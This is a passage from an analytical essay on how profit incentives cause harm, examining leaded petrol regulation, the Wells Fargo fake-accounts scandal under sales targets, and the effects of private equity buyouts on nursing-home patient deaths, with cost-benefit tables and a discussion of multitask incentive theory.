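Nriagu credits the geochemist Clair Patterson with the first effective challenge to Kehoe. Patterson had used lead isotopes to date the Earth, and found that lead from modern surroundings contaminated his samples. Kehoe regarded some lead in the body as natural, and harmless below a threshold. In 1965 Patterson argued that the amounts in ordinary Americans were typical but far from natural, so the people Kehoe took as normal had absorbed a great deal of industrial lead. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, a blood lead level of 10 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL), which American health officials later used as their threshold for action, is about 100 times the estimated level in preindustrial children.

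Kehoe had asked for proof of actual harm, and doctors looked for symptoms such as stomach pain and clumsiness, which typically appear at blood lead levels of about 60 µg/dL. Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured the lead in the teeth of children who had no such symptoms. They reported in 1979 that children with more lead did worse on IQ tests and on measures of language and school behaviour, as *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* recounts.

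The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already proposed a limit on lead in petrol on health grounds in 1972 and issued one in December 1973, though few published studies supported it and officials struggled to find scientists who would back it in public. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* explains that the agency read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm. A federal court upheld the agency in 1976. The legal burden of proof had therefore shifted three years before Needleman's 1979 study, which made it much harder to argue that the agency had been too cautious.

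### Counting the harm

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much lead Americans alive in 2015 had absorbed in early childhood. For the years from 1976, they used blood samples from 11,616 children in a national survey. No comparable survey exists for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead for 1940 to 1975 from leaded petrol sales, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993.

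By this estimate, over 170 million people, more than half the population, had early-childhood blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL, the official level of concern in 2015. About 54 million had levels above 15 µg/dL. In the survey, Black children aged 3 to 5 in the late 1970s averaged 20.8 µg/dL, compared with 14.9 µg/dL for white children.

McFarland and colleagues estimated lost IQ by sorting people into seven bands by blood lead level and taking the midpoint of each band. They applied a rate of IQ loss from earlier studies that had pooled data on children in several countries, then multiplied the loss in each band by the number of people in it. The total was 824,097,690 points, an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, about 5.9 points each.

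The nine-digit IQ total is far more precise than the evidence allows. The published margins of error, such as 2.8 million either way on the 170 million, cover the number of people exposed, and the main text gives no range for the IQ total. The group with the largest estimated loss was born before the national survey began, so its exposure is mostly predicted from petrol sales. The conversion to IQ also relies on observational studies, which have to separate the effect of lead from that of poverty and other disadvantages. Some errors could make the total too low, because the method may miss very high exposure from old paint and pipes, and a blood test does not fully capture years of accumulated lead.

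The total also covers lead from all sources. EPA analysts attributed about half of the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s to petrol, but halving the 824 million would not give petrol's share of the IQ loss, because the first few micrograms do the most damage. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study in which IQ fell by 7.4 points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 µg/dL, and by only 2.5 more between 10 and 30. On those figures, a child at 10 has a third as much lead as a child at 30 but about three-quarters of the IQ loss. Petrol's share therefore depends on whether one counts its lead before or after the lead from paint and pipes. I think petrol probably caused a loss of hundreds of millions of points, but only as a rough order of magnitude.

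The link to crime is more doubtful. Some researchers have credited the removal of lead with much of the fall in crime since the early 1990s, but McFarland and colleagues leave the effect on criminal behaviour for others to estimate. In *The lead-crime hypothesis*, a meta-analysis, Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022) found publication bias, meaning that studies with large effects were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, they still found that lead increases crime, but not by enough to explain most of the fall.

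### Taking the lead out

Health was only one of the EPA's reasons for acting in 1973. Carmakers were about to fit catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins a converter, so the new cars needed unleaded fuel. The 1973 rule capped the average lead content of each refinery's petrol. In 1982 the agency set a limit of 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol and let refineries trade, so one refinery could put 1.20 grams in a gallon if it paid another to put in only 1.00. Refineries that could replace lead cheaply had a reason to cut more than the rule required, and total lead stayed within the limit.

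In 1985 the agency cut the limit to 0.50 grams starting in July and 0.10 grams starting in January 1986. It also proposed to let refineries bank early reductions for later use or sale, which its analysts expected to save about $200 million over three years. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) set out the case for the new limit, with these estimates for 1986 in millions of 1983 dollars:

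| | 1986 |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and extra schooling | 600 |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Pollutants other than lead | 222 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefits** (after rounding) | **7,821** |
| Extra refining cost | 608 |
| **Net benefits** | **7,213** |

Three-quarters of the benefits come from lower blood pressure, mostly through fewer deaths among middle-aged white men. The research behind that figure was so new that EPA did not rely on it in setting the limit. Without the blood pressure benefits, the net benefit is $1,316 million, and the benefits are still about three times the cost. The figure for children is low because it includes only $3,500 for each of the 172,000 children whom the rule would keep from exceeding 25 µg/dL, and nothing for lasting damage or for children who would have been below that level without the rule.

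Savings on maintenance and fuel alone come to $1,101 million, well above the cost of refining. Lead corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, so drivers as a group would have gained from the rule even if lead had been harmless to people. They kept buying leaded petrol partly because it was cheaper at the pump, by three or four times the difference in manufacturing cost, while the repair bills came later. In 1983, about 15 per cent of the vehicles that needed unleaded fuel were running on leaded. Buyers' poor information therefore added to the externality.

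Schwartz (1994) later argued that the analysis had removed cost as an issue and left the two sides to argue about timing. He was judging his own work, but the rule did go through. The campaign group EDF (2011) says the industries selling lead tried to reverse the phase-down in 1978, 1982 and 1985. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and the last country to sell it, Algeria, stopped in 2021. Some light aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

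### Profit, ignorance and weak law

Leaded petrol gave refiners cheap fuel, let GM sell more powerful cars and made money for Ethyl's owners, so there was little sign of a target-purpose gap. The profit-welfare gap was enormous, because most of the lead went to people other than the driver and the filling station. Drivers breathed it too, but as Schwartz and colleagues point out, each bore only a tiny fraction of the damage from their own car. A driver who switched to a more expensive fuel would still have breathed everyone else's exhaust.

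One could object that people did not know any better. *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel* describes the claim that leaded petrol was safe as an error, and most of the public health experts at the 1925 conference wanted proof before a ban. Convincing evidence that low levels of lead reduce IQ came only in 1979. Even an honest research programme in the 1930s might have missed this effect, so the companies cannot be blamed for the whole delay.

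But they knew they had not tested the product when they began to sell it, and several scientists had warned them. They also helped to keep everyone else ignorant. Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official, wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* reporting the "complete safety" of leaded petrol while he was secretly a consultant to Ethyl. In private he told a federal official that he could agree with a colleague who wanted to stop the public using lead, but feared such restrictions would hinder human progress. Russell's line about an industry outwitting everybody else seems fairer for leaded petrol than for fossil fuels as a whole.

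A better objection to blaming profit is that regulation was weak. Kovarik (2021) lists the scarcity of public health rules alongside the prospect of vast profits, and the Surgeon General had no power to ban the product whatever he found. Profit was also not essential, because cheap fuel tempts anybody who doesn't have to account for the damage. At the peak, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, virtually all countries added lead to their fuel, and in some of them the state owned the refineries.

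Weak law left the companies free to act, but the profit motive explains why they wanted to sell lead and why Ethyl wanted a veto over government research. GM's later conduct suggests how much the law mattered. It sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and about a decade later, with limits on exhaust fumes coming into force, it was building cars that ran on unleaded petrol. GM was still trying to make money, but it could no longer sell new cars without cleaning up their exhaust.

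## Wells Fargo: a sales target that produced fake accounts

Ethyl's owners profited from a product that harmed other people. But the owners of Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, lost billions of dollars because branch staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not asked for.

### The cross-sell figure

Cross-selling means selling more products to existing customers. A bank can usually sell a savings account or a credit card to someone who already has a current account more cheaply than it can find a new customer. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), produced by four of the bank's independent directors with a law firm, says Richard Kovacevich brought this strategy from Norwest, a bank that merged with Wells Fargo in 1998. His programme at Norwest was called "GR-8", a play on its goal of eight products per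 household.

From at least 2000 until 2016, the bank told investors how many products it had sold per household. The figure was 6.16 at the end of 2013. According to the statement of facts that Wells Fargo admitted in its February 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, the bank had called cross-selling "the foundation of our business model" and offered the figure's growth as proof of success. Carrie Tolstedt ran the branch network from 2007 to 2016, and part of her pay depended on cross-sell growth. She told investors that selling started with what customers needed.

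The figure included products that customers never used. The bank usually closed an empty current account within 90 days, but an unused debit card could stay open and be counted for up to four years.

Tolstedt and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, raised the sales goals nearly every year until 2013. Colleagues called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Regional managers passed the goals down to branches and individual bankers, and daily reports ranked districts against one another. Each January the bank raised the daily targets for a campaign called Jump into January. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed two lines, and each ran between them to a whiteboard to report the day's sales.

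In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. A quarter has roughly 62 working days, so the extra $550 comes to little more than $2 for each additional sale, which seems too little to explain fraud. Dismissed employees told the bank's investigators that managers had pressed them for sales, and they seldom mentioned the bonus, though they may have been reluctant to admit acting for money. Many staff believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals, and some did lose them.

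### From quotas to forgery

Some ways of meeting a quota did little harm. Bankers held back December accounts so that they would count in January. Others signed up their relatives, and five members of one branch manager's family held 81 accounts, including 24 for a teenage daughter. Some managers in Arizona taught staff to sell a customer several current accounts on the same day. Those customers had agreed to the accounts, but other employees forged signatures or ordered debit cards in customers' names without asking them. They invented PINs for the cards because they got credit for setting up online banking, which required a PIN.

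The bank could see that many new accounts stayed empty, so it also began to measure quality, using the share of new accounts that customers put money into. From 2010, district managers risked losing pay if their share fell below 85 per cent. Some staff then moved money from a customer's real account into the fake one, a practice known as simulated funding. The bank also surveyed customers about service, and some staff entered false phone numbers so that nobody could reach the customers. Faking each new measure in this way is an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

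Fake sales also raised the next year's target. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 accounts that customers want and 200 that they don't, and head office asks for 5 per cent growth. The new target is 1,260. If real demand stays at 1,000, the branch now needs 260 unwanted accounts, 30 per cent more than the year before. Wells Fargo's regional managers complained to Tolstedt's team about this effect and called the unwanted accounts "junk".

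Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, then fell after the bank eased its goals. On their own, these numbers are weak evidence that the goals were to blame, because the bank was also looking harder for misconduct and the *Los Angeles Times* had just written about it. The January figures are stronger evidence. In every year from 2008, customers put money into a smaller share of the accounts opened in January, when sales targets went up, than in an average month, although the staff were much the same. People may have less to deposit after Christmas, but the share for the whole year also fell, from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, as the goals got harder to reach. It passed 95 per cent by 2016, after the bank had lowered the goals and tightened its checks.

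Senior managers rarely had to order the misconduct. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of employees who had left after investigations, and only nine included an accusation that a district manager had explicitly directed misconduct. Junior staff accused their own branch managers more often. The lawyers did not choose the records at random, so the count is only a rough guide.

### Accounts, refunds and penalties

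On 8 September 2016, Wells Fargo settled with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Los Angeles, and the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Consultants had searched for suspicious accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016) lists 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised.

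The "may" is necessary because the consultants looked for suspicious patterns and did not ask each customer. The bureau concluded only that staff had opened hundreds of thousands of unauthorised deposit accounts and applied for tens of thousands of unauthorised cards. But the search covered just over four years, and the bank later admitted to opening millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and other products from 2002 to 2016.

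About 85,000 of the suspect deposit accounts had incurred some $2 million in fees, and about 14,000 of the card accounts had incurred $403,145. The bank agreed to refund customers and to set aside at least $5 million to do so. It had fired roughly 5,300 employees since January 2011, almost all of them from the branches.

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Fees on the suspect accounts | 2.4 |
| Penalties in September 2016 | 185 |
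| Settlement in February 2020 | 3,000 |
| Fall in the bank's market value after the 2016 settlements | about 7,800 |

The 2016 penalties were $100 million to the CFPB, $35 million to the Comptroller and $50 million to Los Angeles (CFPB, 2016). In 2020 the bank admitted to creating false bank records and to identity theft, and $500 million of the $3 billion was for investors who had lost money, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. Adding the fall in market value to the penalties would count some losses twice, since share prices already reflect the fines that investors expect. Customers also suffered harm beyond the fees. Some ended up with worse credit ratings, and staff misused the personal details of many more.

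On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, capped the bank's assets until it improved its governance and controls, in an order cited by House Financial Services Committee Democrats. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### When a bonus does worse than flat pay

Economists had explained 25 years before the 2016 settlements why a sales bonus can backfire even if nobody commits fraud. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why many firms pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. The standard theory was that employers should pay for results wherever they can measure them, but tie pay to results less closely when luck plays a large part, because employees dislike risk.

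In their model, an employee divides her effort among several tasks. With one measured task, the employer and employee together gain

B − C − ½rα²σ²,

where B is the value of her work and C is what the effort costs her. The last term is the cost of an uncertain income. It depends on her dislike of risk (r), the size of the bonus for each unit of measured output (α) and how noisy the measure is (σ²). When the job has only one task, risk is the only reason to keep the bonus small. With several tasks, a larger bonus can also reduce B, because it draws time away from work that the employer can't measure.

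Suppose a banker splits her time between selling accounts, which the bank counts, and serving customers, which it doesn't. The value of her day is

100 × √(sales hours × service hours).

On flat pay, the employee willingly spends 2 hours selling and 2 hours on service, and produces 100 × √(2 × 2) = 200. A sales bonus gets her to work 8 hours, but she spends them all selling and produces 100 × √(8 × 0) = 0. The bonus would do better than flat pay if she still spent a little over half an hour on service. For example, 7.4 hours of selling and 0.6 of service produce about 211. So the damage comes from a bonus strong enough to push service close to zero.

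This result depends on the two tasks being complements, meaning that an hour of one is worth more when the employee also does some of the other. If each hour of either task always added 50, flat pay would still produce 200 but the bonus would produce 400. If the tasks were not complements, flat pay would produce more than the bonus only if an hour of service were worth more than three times as much as an hour of selling. Treating them as complements seems about right for a bank, because an account is worth little unless somebody has found out whether the customer wants it.

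Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as an employee's other tasks become harder to measure, and that a fixed wage can be best. Their model also allows for activities that raise the measure without helping the employer, such as manipulating accounts. Opening an account without the customer's consent is one such activity, and it takes far less time than a real sale. The threat of dismissal has much the same effect as a bonus, except that an employee who falls short can lose a whole salary.

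They also suggest separating the jobs, so that one person does the easily measured work and another does the rest. Wells Fargo instead abolished product sales goals from October 2016, made fixed pay a larger share of earnings and tied bonuses to customer service. It also began emailing customers after opening an account to check that they had agreed to it. The email makes consent easier to measure, so the bank no longer has to rely on the banker's word.

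Tolstedt recognized the problem herself in 2004, when she warned in an email that a bank is "asking for trouble" if it pays its staff on sales per day alone.

### What the owners lost

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer chooses pay to suit its own purpose. Wells Fargo's owners presumably wanted customers who would buy more products and use them, but the bank rewarded staff for opening accounts. The suspect accounts brought in a little over $1 each in fees, and the bank's directors found that low-quality accounts lost money. The penalties alone were more than a thousand times the fees. The case was therefore mainly a target-purpose gap, whereas leaded petrol involved almost none. It was also partly a profit-welfare gap, because the bank had no plan to compensate customers for the misuse of their names until regulators intervened.

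Shareholders who sold before September 2016 may have got a better price because of the cross-sell figure, at the expense of those who bought their shares. The fake accounts may have raised that figure only slightly. When consultants to the directors removed the suspected fakes and every empty account they had identified, the figure never fell by more than 0.04.

Products that customers had agreed to but did not use probably distorted the cross-selling figure more than fake accounts did. In its 2020 settlement, the bank admitted that up to a tenth of the products in the figure had gone unused for a year. In 2013, the bank advertised record cross-selling to investors after the figure rose by 0.11 products per household. Adding a money-transfer service to the count accounted for 0.04 of the rise, and products that had been inactive for at least a year accounted for the rest, so the growth did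 not come from customers using more products.

### Why the owners did not stop it

Most of the shareholders' losses came only after outsiders exposed the practice. Before that, an unwanted account cost the bank very little, and Raphaelson reportedly thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. He may have been right if the only measure was the next quarter's profit. Shareholders who cared only about profit would have had no strong reason to object unless they foresaw the scandal.

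Shareholders also lacked the information. In 2015 Tolstedt's team developed a version of the cross-sell figure that left out unused products, but the bank never published it, partly because Tolstedt and others feared that investors would ask about past sales practices. In 2012 the head of deposit products had said she kept setting unattainable goals because she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". The bank had promised investors that the figure would grow, which made it awkward to admit that the growth had been a mistake.

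John Stumpf, the chief executive, learned in late 2013 that the branch network was dismissing about 1 per cent of its staff each year over sales practices. He was pleased, because he took this to mean the other 99 per cent were behaving properly. But the 1 per cent included only staff the bank had caught, and it was dismissing that many every year. Stumpf also believed in leaving each division alone, under the slogan "run it like you own it". Republican staff of the House Committee on Financial Services contrast this approach with that of the rest of the industry.

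The directors say that managers misled them. In May 2015 a board committee asked how many employees had been dismissed across the branch network and was told 230, which was far too low. The directors learned the full number, 5,300, from the settlements. However, their own report shows that in May 2016 another committee received accurate figures of 1,327 dismissals for 2014 and 960 for 2015. Some directors therefore knew of more than 2,000 dismissals about four months before the public did.

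Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that the directors had largely ignored their own part in the scandal. The directors, who were judging themselves, did admit that they should have pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. An adviser to shareholders urged votes against 12 of the 15 directors, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed for the investigation, and her lawyers strongly disagreed with its findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017).

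### Staff who objected

Yudkowsky thought that employees who might balk were one limit on what a corporation can do. Wells Fargo had many such employees. An internal investigator projected 680 cases of sales manipulation for 2004, up from 63 in 2000, and in 2005 a manager in the same field described the problem as "spiraling out of control". Branch staff complained regularly. The personnel department recorded much of this but had no system for combining the complaints, so each looked like a problem with one employee or one branch.

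By 2012 several regional heads were telling Tolstedt that the goals were too high and encouraged misconduct. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, also spoke to the bank's chief risk officer, and Tolstedt told her to stop. Tolstedt's team treated the objections as haggling over targets or an excuse for poor management. The team lowered the goals for 2013, perhaps partly because of the complaints, but not enough to make them achievable.

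Employees who simply refused to fake accounts limited the damage more than the complaints did, though they did not change the quota. From 2012 the bank often lowered its goals partway through the year, and staff still mostly missed them. If everyone had been willing to fake enough accounts to reach the target, there would have been far more fake accounts.

One reason is that the bank could easily replace anyone who left. Annual staff turnover in the branches was at least 30 per cent every year from 2011 to 2015, and it reached 41 per cent in 2012. A witness recalled Tolstedt's view that there would always be people willing to work in the branches. The bank also tended to promote whoever sold the most, and some of these people took bad practices with them to their next branch. A system like this probably loses scrupulous employees faster than less scrupulous ones, although nobody seems to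 have measured that.

Outsiders had more success than insiders in getting the bank to change. Many witnesses told the directors' lawyers that the *Los Angeles Times* articles had sped up reform, and the bank announced the end of its sales goals five days after the 2016 settlements. Regional managers had spent years asking the bank to stop rewarding staff for selling extra current accounts to people who already had one. In 2015 one of them wrote that they should keep trying because somebody would one day ask why those accounts had counted towards the goal. In 2016 Tolstedt agreed to a pilot that would not count them, but the bank abolished the goals before it began.

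## Nursing homes bought by private equity firms

American nursing homes offer something closer to an experiment on the effects of profit incentives than the Wells Fargo scandal does. Nobody can observe what would have happened at Wells Fargo under different owners, so researchers cannot separate the damage caused by the bank's incentives from the damage caused by the people who ran it. About 70 per cent of American nursing homes operate for profit, and private equity firms, which have an unusually strong incentive to raise profits quickly, have bought well over a thousand of those. Researchers can follow a home before and after a private equity firm buys it, and compare how its patients fare with how patients fare at homes that private equity firms did not buy.

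### Debt, a deadline and a fixed price

A private equity firm raises money from investors to buy companies and tries to sell each one at a profit, usually after three to seven years. The firm's managers typically keep a fifth of the profit. They borrow most of the purchase price, and the company they buy has to repay the debt. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studies how these buyouts affect nursing homes.

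Suppose a firm buys a chain of homes for 100 million, using 25 million from investors and 75 million of debt. Leaving interest aside, if the chain's value rises by 10 per cent, the investors' stake grows from 25 million to 35 million, a gain of 40 per cent. If the value falls by 25 per cent, the investors lose their entire 25 million.

The Carlyle Group bought the HCR ManorCare chain in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, roughly three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, enough on paper to repay the original debt and recover most of the investors' money. ManorCare then had to rent the buildings it had owned. It could not keep up with its rent and interest and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

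A nursing home that needs more cash can't simply raise its prices. Three-quarters of the average home's revenue comes from the government, mostly through two programmes. Medicare insures people over 65 and covers short stays after hospital treatment, while Medicaid covers long stays for people with little money. Gupta and colleagues report that Medicare pays roughly $515 a day and Medicaid $209, however good the care is. Looking after one more patient costs about $160 a day on average, though probably more for Medicare patients. So a home can increase its profit by filling its beds, attracting Medicare patients or spending less on care. Nurses account for about half of its operating costs.

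### What patients and families can judge

Many patients can't recognise bad care and go elsewhere, so homes that provide it don't reliably lose business to competitors. About one in six patients in the study arrived with dementia. Half chose a home within 4.8 miles of where they lived, and a third went to the nearest one. The median Medicare stay lasts 27 days, which leaves little time to find out that the care is poor and move. Price is no guide to quality either, because the government sets it and pays most of the bill.

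*Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*, a Swedish study, cites research in which for-profit homes gave worse care to residents who had dementia or no living relatives. These residents are the least able to complain or have someone complain for them.

Some owners provide good care anyway, because they want a good reputation or feel bound by an unwritten promise to patients and the government. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a new owner with a shorter time horizon may be well placed to break promises that the old owner kept. The bidder in Hart and Zingales's model does much the same when it buys a clean company and stops using its pollution filter.

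Before anyone looked at the data, it was also reasonable to expect buyouts to improve care. Private equity firms have raised productivity in other industries, and a nursing home with better managers and easier access to credit might take better care of its patients.

### Comparing patients by distance

Gupta and colleagues used records from 2000 to 2017, covering about 12,400 for-profit homes a year, and identified 1,674 homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. To study deaths, they followed 4.2 million Medicare patients who entered a home between 2005 and 2016, counting only each patient's first stay. All the homes were for-profit, so the results show the effect of strengthening a profit motive that already existed.

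The simplest method takes the change in each home's death rate after its buyout and subtracts the change over the same years at homes with other owners. By this method, private equity ownership raised the share of patients who died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving by 0.3 percentage points, compared with an average of about 18 per cent.

That figure is probably too low. After a buyout, new patients were less likely to have dementia or depression, and they needed less help with everyday tasks. Healthier patients should die less often, which would hide some of the harm from worse care.

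The researchers dealt with this by using patients' home locations. For each patient, they took the distance to the nearest private equity nursing home and subtracted the distance to the nearest one with another kind of owner. A patient is 2.6 percentage points more likely to enter a private equity home if this difference is five miles lower. The difference also changes as firms buy and sell homes, so two people from the same street may face different choices a few years apart.

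Division then gives the effect on deaths. Suppose one group of patients is 20 percentage points more likely than another to enter a private equity home, purely because of location, and its death rate is 0.4 percentage points higher. If location affects deaths only through the choice of home, the extra 20 patients in every hundred who enter private equity homes account for the whole difference. Private equity ownership therefore raised their risk of dying by 0.4/0.20 = 2 percentage points.

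This method would fail if people who live near private equity homes were sicker to begin with, but they look very similar to people who live farther away. In the half of the sample living relatively close to a private equity home, the average age was 81.10 and 23 per cent had heart failure. In the other half, the average age was 81.16 and 24 per cent had heart failure.

### More deaths and higher bills

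The distance comparison raises the estimated effect on deaths to 1.95 percentage points, or 11 per cent of the average death rate, and reverses the result for spending. The table gives the effect of private equity ownership by each method, in percentage points except for the bills.

| | Average | Before and after buyout | Comparing by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died during the stay or within 90 days | 18% | +0.3 | +2.0 |
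| Became less mobile | 52% | +3.2 | +1.5 |
| Had more pain | 26% | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| Developed pressure ulcers | 8% | +0.7 | No clear effect |
| Bill for the stay | $13,100 | −2.5% | +8% |
| Bill for the stay and the next 90 days | $20,800 | −1.6% | +6% |

The 8 per cent increase in bills comes to about $1,000 a stay, and Medicare pays nearly all of it. Bills may be higher partly because private equity homes keep patients who would otherwise have left early. Medicare covers the full cost of the first 20 days, so those extra days are profitable. The distance results for mobility and pain are not statistically significant at the usual level, so these measures only modestly support the finding on deaths.

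The estimate for deaths is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.7 points and a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 points. Five deals account for more than half of the homes, and homes in the same deal may have a lot in common. When Gupta and colleagues allow for this, the lower end of the range falls to about 0.2 points.

The finding held up in most of the researchers' checks. They found no such effect when they pretended that the buyouts had happened earlier than they did. The effect was about 4 points in the five largest deals, where the firms bought chains that already had more than 100 homes and stayed about the same size, so the harm does not seem to come from independent homes joining a big company. One check is less reassuring, because the estimate rises from 1.95 points to 2.85 without adjustments for age and illness. Those adjustments should make little difference if distance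 sorted patients at random.

The risk of death rose by about 2 percentage points for both healthier and sicker patients. Healthier patients had a lower risk to begin with, so this was a relative increase of 14 per cent for them and about 7 per cent for the sicker group. The patients most inclined to enter a private equity home were harmed the most, while those least inclined did no worse there and perhaps slightly better. Gupta and colleagues think the most inclined patients may know less about the homes they are choosing between.

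### Five minutes of care

After a buyout, the nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses who do most of the daily care worked five minutes (0.083 hours) less per patient per day, a decrease of about 3 per cent. Registered nurses, who have the most training and whom regulators watch most closely, worked a little over two minutes more, an increase of 10 per cent.

Losing five minutes of care is probably not enough to cause the death of one patient in 50. Gupta and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that each extra hour of care reduces deaths by 15 per cent. At that rate, losing five minutes would raise deaths by 1.25 per cent, or about a quarter of a percentage point, which is an eighth of the effect they found. Unnecessarily long stays may explain some of the rest, but nobody has measured how much.

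*Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021), an early draft of the paper, also reported that going to a private equity home raised a patient's chance of taking antipsychotic drugs by 50 per cent. Doctors discourage these drugs for old people because they are associated with higher mortality. The revised paper does not include this result among its main findings, so it is weaker evidence than the result on deaths.

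The homes' net income stayed about the same after the buyouts, while interest payments more than tripled, rent rose by 77 per cent and management fees rose by about 6 per cent. The fees go to the private equity firm, and the homes pay rent because their buildings were sold to raise cash for investors. The owners can therefore make money even when a home reports almost no profit. Staffing and quality ratings fell more at homes that had large liabilities before the buyout, which suggests that debt contributed to the declines.

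The homes appear to have done what their new owners wanted, so there is little sign of a target-purpose gap. The profit-welfare gap harmed taxpayers and the homes' patients, who were customers but paid only a small part of the bill.

### Where the 22,500 deaths come from

Gupta and colleagues estimated about 22,500 additional deaths by multiplying the increase in the risk of death by the number of Medicare stays at private equity homes over 12 years.

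At an extra risk of 1.95 percentage points per stay, it would take about 1.15 million stays to produce 22,500 deaths. That is almost twice the 590,000 private equity patients in the sample used for the estimate. The sample counts each person once and leaves out areas where one kind of home is much further away than the other. For those 590,000 patients alone, the same extra risk gives about 11,500 deaths. The 22,500 figure depends on the extra risk being the same for stays outside the sample.

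The margin of error matters even more, because across 1.15 million stays, a range of 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points corresponds to about 7,000 to 38,000 deaths.

Gupta and colleagues also estimate the loss at 172,400 years of life, worth $22.4 billion. This is almost eight years per death, which seems long for patients who were 81 on average and had just been in hospital. They acknowledge the figure is too high if the patients who died were older than the rest.

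### Studies that found less harm

Earlier research found less evidence of harm. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Stevenson and Grabowski that found little connection between private equity ownership and changes in quality. Huang and Bowblis (2019) used a similar distance method to study long-stay residents in five Ohio chains and found little evidence of decline, but they did not study deaths. A smaller study that leaves out deaths, the most serious outcome, could easily miss what Gupta and colleagues found, and private equity ownership may also affect long-stay residents differently.

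Some later evidence suggests that private equity buyouts harm long-stay residents too. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared 9,632 long-stay residents of homes that private equity firms had bought with about 250,000 residents of other for-profit homes. After the buyouts, residents cost more to care for, made more emergency visits and had more hospital admissions for conditions that good routine care can often control.

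The evidence on staff is mixed. *Nursing home finances associated with real estate investment trust and private equity* covers 2011 to 2019 and links private equity investment to an 8 per cent fall in total wages per resident per day. It finds no clear change in profits or nursing wages, so most of the fall may have been in the wages of other staff, such as cooks and cleaners.

A spokeswoman for the American Investment Council, which represents the private equity industry, told CBS News that the 2021 draft was inconsistent with other research, particularly from the COVID-19 pandemic. Gupta and colleagues report that two studies found private equity homes did as well as other homes or better during the pandemic. But their own data on deaths stop in 2016, and a home could handle a pandemic well and still give worse care in other years.

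There is little research on private equity and nursing homes. In *Care or Profit?*, Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025) searched five databases and found 343 articles, but only 12 studies met their criteria.

### Restaurants and competition

Buyouts had the opposite effect on restaurants. *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2016) used health inspection records to follow restaurant chains before and after private equity firms bought them, and found that the restaurants became cleaner, safer and better maintained. The study covered 118 chains with about 3,400 restaurants, according to Lundquist College's *Private Equity and Restaurants*.

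The improvement was larger in restaurants that the chains ran themselves than in franchised ones, which share the brand but have independent operators, so the new owner has less control over them. The new owners therefore probably caused the change. A 2014 draft by Bernstein and Sheen also found slightly fewer employees and lower menu prices, so cutting costs does not always make the product worse.

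The contrast between restaurants and nursing homes suggests that stronger profit incentives do the most harm where buyers cannot judge quality or switch to another seller. The first welfare theorem assumes, among other things, that buyers are informed, and restaurants come much closer to meeting that condition than nursing homes do. A diner who has a bad meal can go elsewhere next time. Nursing homes admitted about 3 per cent more patients after a buyout, even though their official ratings had fallen. The extra patients seem to have come from rival homes, because total admissions in the area did not rise.

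However, restaurants and nursing homes differ in other ways, including who pays. Diners can't see most of what a health inspector checks, either. The chain's fear that a food-poisoning scandal would drive customers away from every branch may protect diners more than their own judgement does.

In *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2025) avoided this difficulty by comparing nursing homes with one another. Where many homes competed for patients, private equity owners increased spending on staff by $2.08 per patient per day. Where there was less competition, they still hired more registered nurses but offset the cost by cutting other nursing staff. The effect of competition appeared even among homes bought in the same deal, so it can't be due to different firms choosing different areas. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that private equity owners respond more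 strongly to competition than other owners do, and take more advantage of its absence.

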